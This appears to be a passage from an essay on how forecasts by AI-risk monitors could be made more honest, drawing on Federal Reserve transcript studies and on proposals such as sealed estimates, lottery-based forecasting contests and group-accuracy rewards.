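The simplest remedy for herding is to collect sealed estimates and publish them together. In the earlier example, this would have let the public reach the 63% that the three monitors' combined evidence justified, instead of the 10% it reached when they reported in turn.

An organisation can do the same internally. Each team member writes down an estimate and the reasons for it, the team discusses them, and everyone may then revise. Publishing both rounds would show readers how much the team agreed before anyone had heard the others' opinions. Publishing only the first round would leave out what people learned from the discussion.

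Deadlines delay news, a serious drawback if the evidence is urgent. Sealing also doesn't address reliance on shared data, such as the time-horizon chart many monitors use.

AI monitors have adopted part of this. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of individual forecasts, from 35% to 65%, for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The range shows that the forecasters disagree, but not what each would have said alone, because they had worked together on the forecasts. METR's November assessment gave no individual estimates.

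### What publicity did to the Federal Reserve

Publishing individual opinions might make people conform more, because it exposes those who hold them. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the 19-member body that sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said once they knew the public would read it.

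Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) tested whether publicity made members less willing to disagree. Their 2004 working paper found that members did become more reluctant to voice dissent, both on short-term interest rates and on the likely direction of future policy.

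Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also looked for benefits of transparency. They used software to identify the topics members discussed in 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006. Because the economy also changed over those years, they compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to earn.

The effect differed between the two main parts of each meeting. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. After 1993, newcomers' use of numbers and range of topics there increased relative to those of experienced members. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. There, newcomers began to speak up less often, cover fewer topics and use less dissenting language. Even so, they gained influence over which topics their colleagues, particularly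 Greenspan, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

Influence over a meeting's topics is only indirect evidence of better decisions. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates how often members recommended the right policy. Publicity reduced dissent on average but raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, with gains in recessions and losses in booms. In the model, members who habitually favoured higher or lower rates suppressed that leaning to look competent and unbiased, so some of the lost dissent had reflected bias. The accuracy result is less certain than the fall in dissent because the researchers had to infer from the model which policy was right.

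AI evaluators could copy the part that worked by publishing prepared estimates and keeping the discussion private. They could also have the most senior person speak last, since Federal Reserve committee members conformed mainly after Greenspan had stated his preference. Delaying publication of the discussion probably wouldn't be enough, because members changed how they spoke even though the transcripts stayed secret for five years. Recording the discussion might also move it elsewhere. In the week before a meeting, Greenspan visited the other Washington-based members to explain which way he was leaning, and no transcript covers those conversations.

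### Contests that don't reward exaggeration

A prize for first place can reward dishonest forecasts even under a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and her only rival publishes 90%. If she honestly publishes 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she publishes 91%, she wins if it does. Real contestants reason this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games.

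A contest can also make its strongest entrant too cautious. In an example from *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, one forecaster is 90% sure of the answer to each of at least 32 questions, while the rivals know nothing and publish 50%. The informed forecaster is more likely to win by publishing 70%, halfway to the rivals' answer, than by publishing 90%, because this lowers the risk of losing through bad luck. A prize for the best AI forecaster might therefore lead a well-informed monitor to publish forecasts closer to the crowd's, even as it led weaker monitors to publish extreme ones.

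Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if the winner depends only on the forecasts and outcomes. They therefore add a lottery. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of winning, and the organiser adjusts it according to how the forecaster's score compares with everyone else's:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

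The scores come from a proper scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as Brier's. The table shows what the first forecaster expects in each kind of contest.

| Published probability | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 91% | 80% | 49.9% |

The lottery rewards honesty only slightly, and it will often give the prize to the worse forecaster. To reduce this problem, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win.

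Identifying the better forecaster by lottery can take many questions. If the true chance were always 80%, the more accurate of these two forecasters would need about 27,000 questions for a 95% chance of winning the most lotteries. Adding up the scores would identify her with the same confidence after about 170 questions, if both forecasters were honest. If her rival always published 50%, she would need only about 330 questions under the lottery system. AI monitors have fewer than that, and their questions aren't independent, because one surprise about the pace of research would affect most of the answers.

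Another design tries to reduce the role of luck. *WOMAC* (2025) shows that, for a wide range of beliefs, forecasters in a contest would report honestly if the organiser could score them against each event's true probability instead of its outcome. Nobody can observe that probability, so the organiser estimates it from all the forecasts. For AI, this estimate would be only as good as the evidence the monitors shared.

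With so few questions, it would be more practical to publish every monitor's score without offering a prize. Journalists could still rank the monitors, but a monitor would lose less by coming second.

### Rewarding the group's accuracy

Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, proposes paying all forecasters according to the accuracy of their average. An average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to information that everyone has, because each forecaster includes it. An expert who wants the average to be right will correct for this by giving extra weight to evidence that no one else has seen.

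Peker tested this with biased coins. Participants all saw the same 10 sample flips, and those in the role of expert also saw 10 private flips. They then predicted how many heads would come up in 100 flips. In one study, each expert was in a group of 5, 10 or 30, and the other members were computer programs that had access only to the shared flips.

Suppose the shared flips gave 5 heads and the private flips gave 7. All 20 flips suggest 60 heads in 100. The four programs in a group of 5 would predict 50, so an honest prediction of 60 would bring the average to only 52. The expert would have to predict 100 to raise the average to 60.

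On average, experts exaggerated toward their private evidence when their pay depended on the group, but not significantly in small winner-take-all contests between experts. But the task was unusually clear because the experts knew exactly what the programs had seen, while an AI monitor would have to guess how much of its evidence other monitors already had.

The method also makes each individual forecast misleading. A newspaper that quoted the expert's prediction of 100 heads would report something the expert didn't believe. Because everyone receives the same reward, a lazy forecaster earns as much as a careful one, and the audience can't use the forecasts to judge which forecasters are good. AI monitors could instead publish two numbers, one based on public data alone and one that includes private evidence. Readers could then combine several monitors' reports without counting the public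 data more than once.

### Keeping score of warnings and silence

A monitor that publishes a probability, such as 17%, instead of an alarm gives its audience a fair way to judge a warning that doesn't come true. If it issues many warnings at 17%, about one in six should come true, and the audience can check this. People in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment also made better decisions when they saw probabilities. However, one failed warning at 17% is weak evidence about whether the number was right, so publishing probabilities helps a monitor with dozens of forecasts much more than a monitor with one.

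A monitor that must publish on a fixed schedule can't avoid scrutiny by staying silent. In the earlier example, people checked only warnings, so the monitor had to be more than 80% sure before it warned. If it had to publish a probability every quarter, people could check its low forecasts too. AI Futures' plan for quarterly updates comes close to this rule. But a monitor with nothing new to report may feel obliged to change its number anyway.

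Weather services report the share of tornadoes that had a warning as well as the share of warnings that were false. A monitor could keep a similar record, but somebody else should decide which events belong on it, since the monitor would be tempted to leave out the ones it missed. Missed events also should not count much more than false alarms, or the monitor would do best to warn constantly.

Lifland and colleagues set a good example of openness about a missed event by investigating why their model had not predicted the speed-up implied by METR's findings. They examined whether the model's settings or its structure were to blame, but reached no strong conclusion. Admitting this miss was probably easier than admitting a false alarm would have been, because events had moved toward their *AI 2027* scenario.

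When a warning doesn't come true, the monitor should explain whether its evidence was wrong, the event was always unlikely, or people prevented it. Such explanations can become excuses, so the monitor should write down in advance what would count as prevention. Lifland and colleagues' forecast that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition is reasonable, because they are urging companies to slow down and would not want to be marked wrong if they succeeded. But unless they define "substantial" before the end of 2027, they could use almost any delay to excuse a wrong forecast.

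### Rules that work against each other

Anonymity would protect a monitor from being the only one publicly wrong, but readers couldn't check the monitor's record or financial interests, and the monitor would have less reason to work carefully. Comparisons of named and anonymous economic forecasts don't settle how much anonymity helps, because forecasters often send the same numbers to both kinds of survey. As a compromise, a third party could keep the names secret and publish each forecaster's scores under a permanent code number. This would work poorly for evaluators with inside access, since readers could easily guess who had written a forecast based on Anthropic's internal data.

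AI monitors have mostly chosen to be open. Forecasters such as Greenblatt and Cotra publish dated predictions under their own names, and forecasting sites such as Metaculus score predictions about AI with proper scoring rules. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and in its review of the August report, METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. Publishing such disagreements gives some protection to later monitors who want to dissent.

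The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that this openness could also make junior evaluators more reluctant to contradict senior ones. Sealed estimates would help, and they needn't be anonymous. An organisation could publish each person's first estimate under their name once everyone had submitted one. Evaluators would still risk looking wrong, but they couldn't reduce that risk by copying a colleague.

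Group rewards conflict more directly with individual scores, because group rewards encourage experts to exaggerate while individual scores encourage them to be honest, so an organiser has to choose between them. Group rewards make sense if people will use only the average report. AI monitors' reports usually reach the public one at a time, so individual scores suit them better.

None of these rules protects an evaluator from losing access to the company it assesses. A proper scoring rule gives METR no reason to publish an unwelcome finding if publishing it would end the access that produced the evidence. The evaluator needs a contract that guarantees continued access and the right to publish, or a law that doesn't leave decisions about access and publication to the company.
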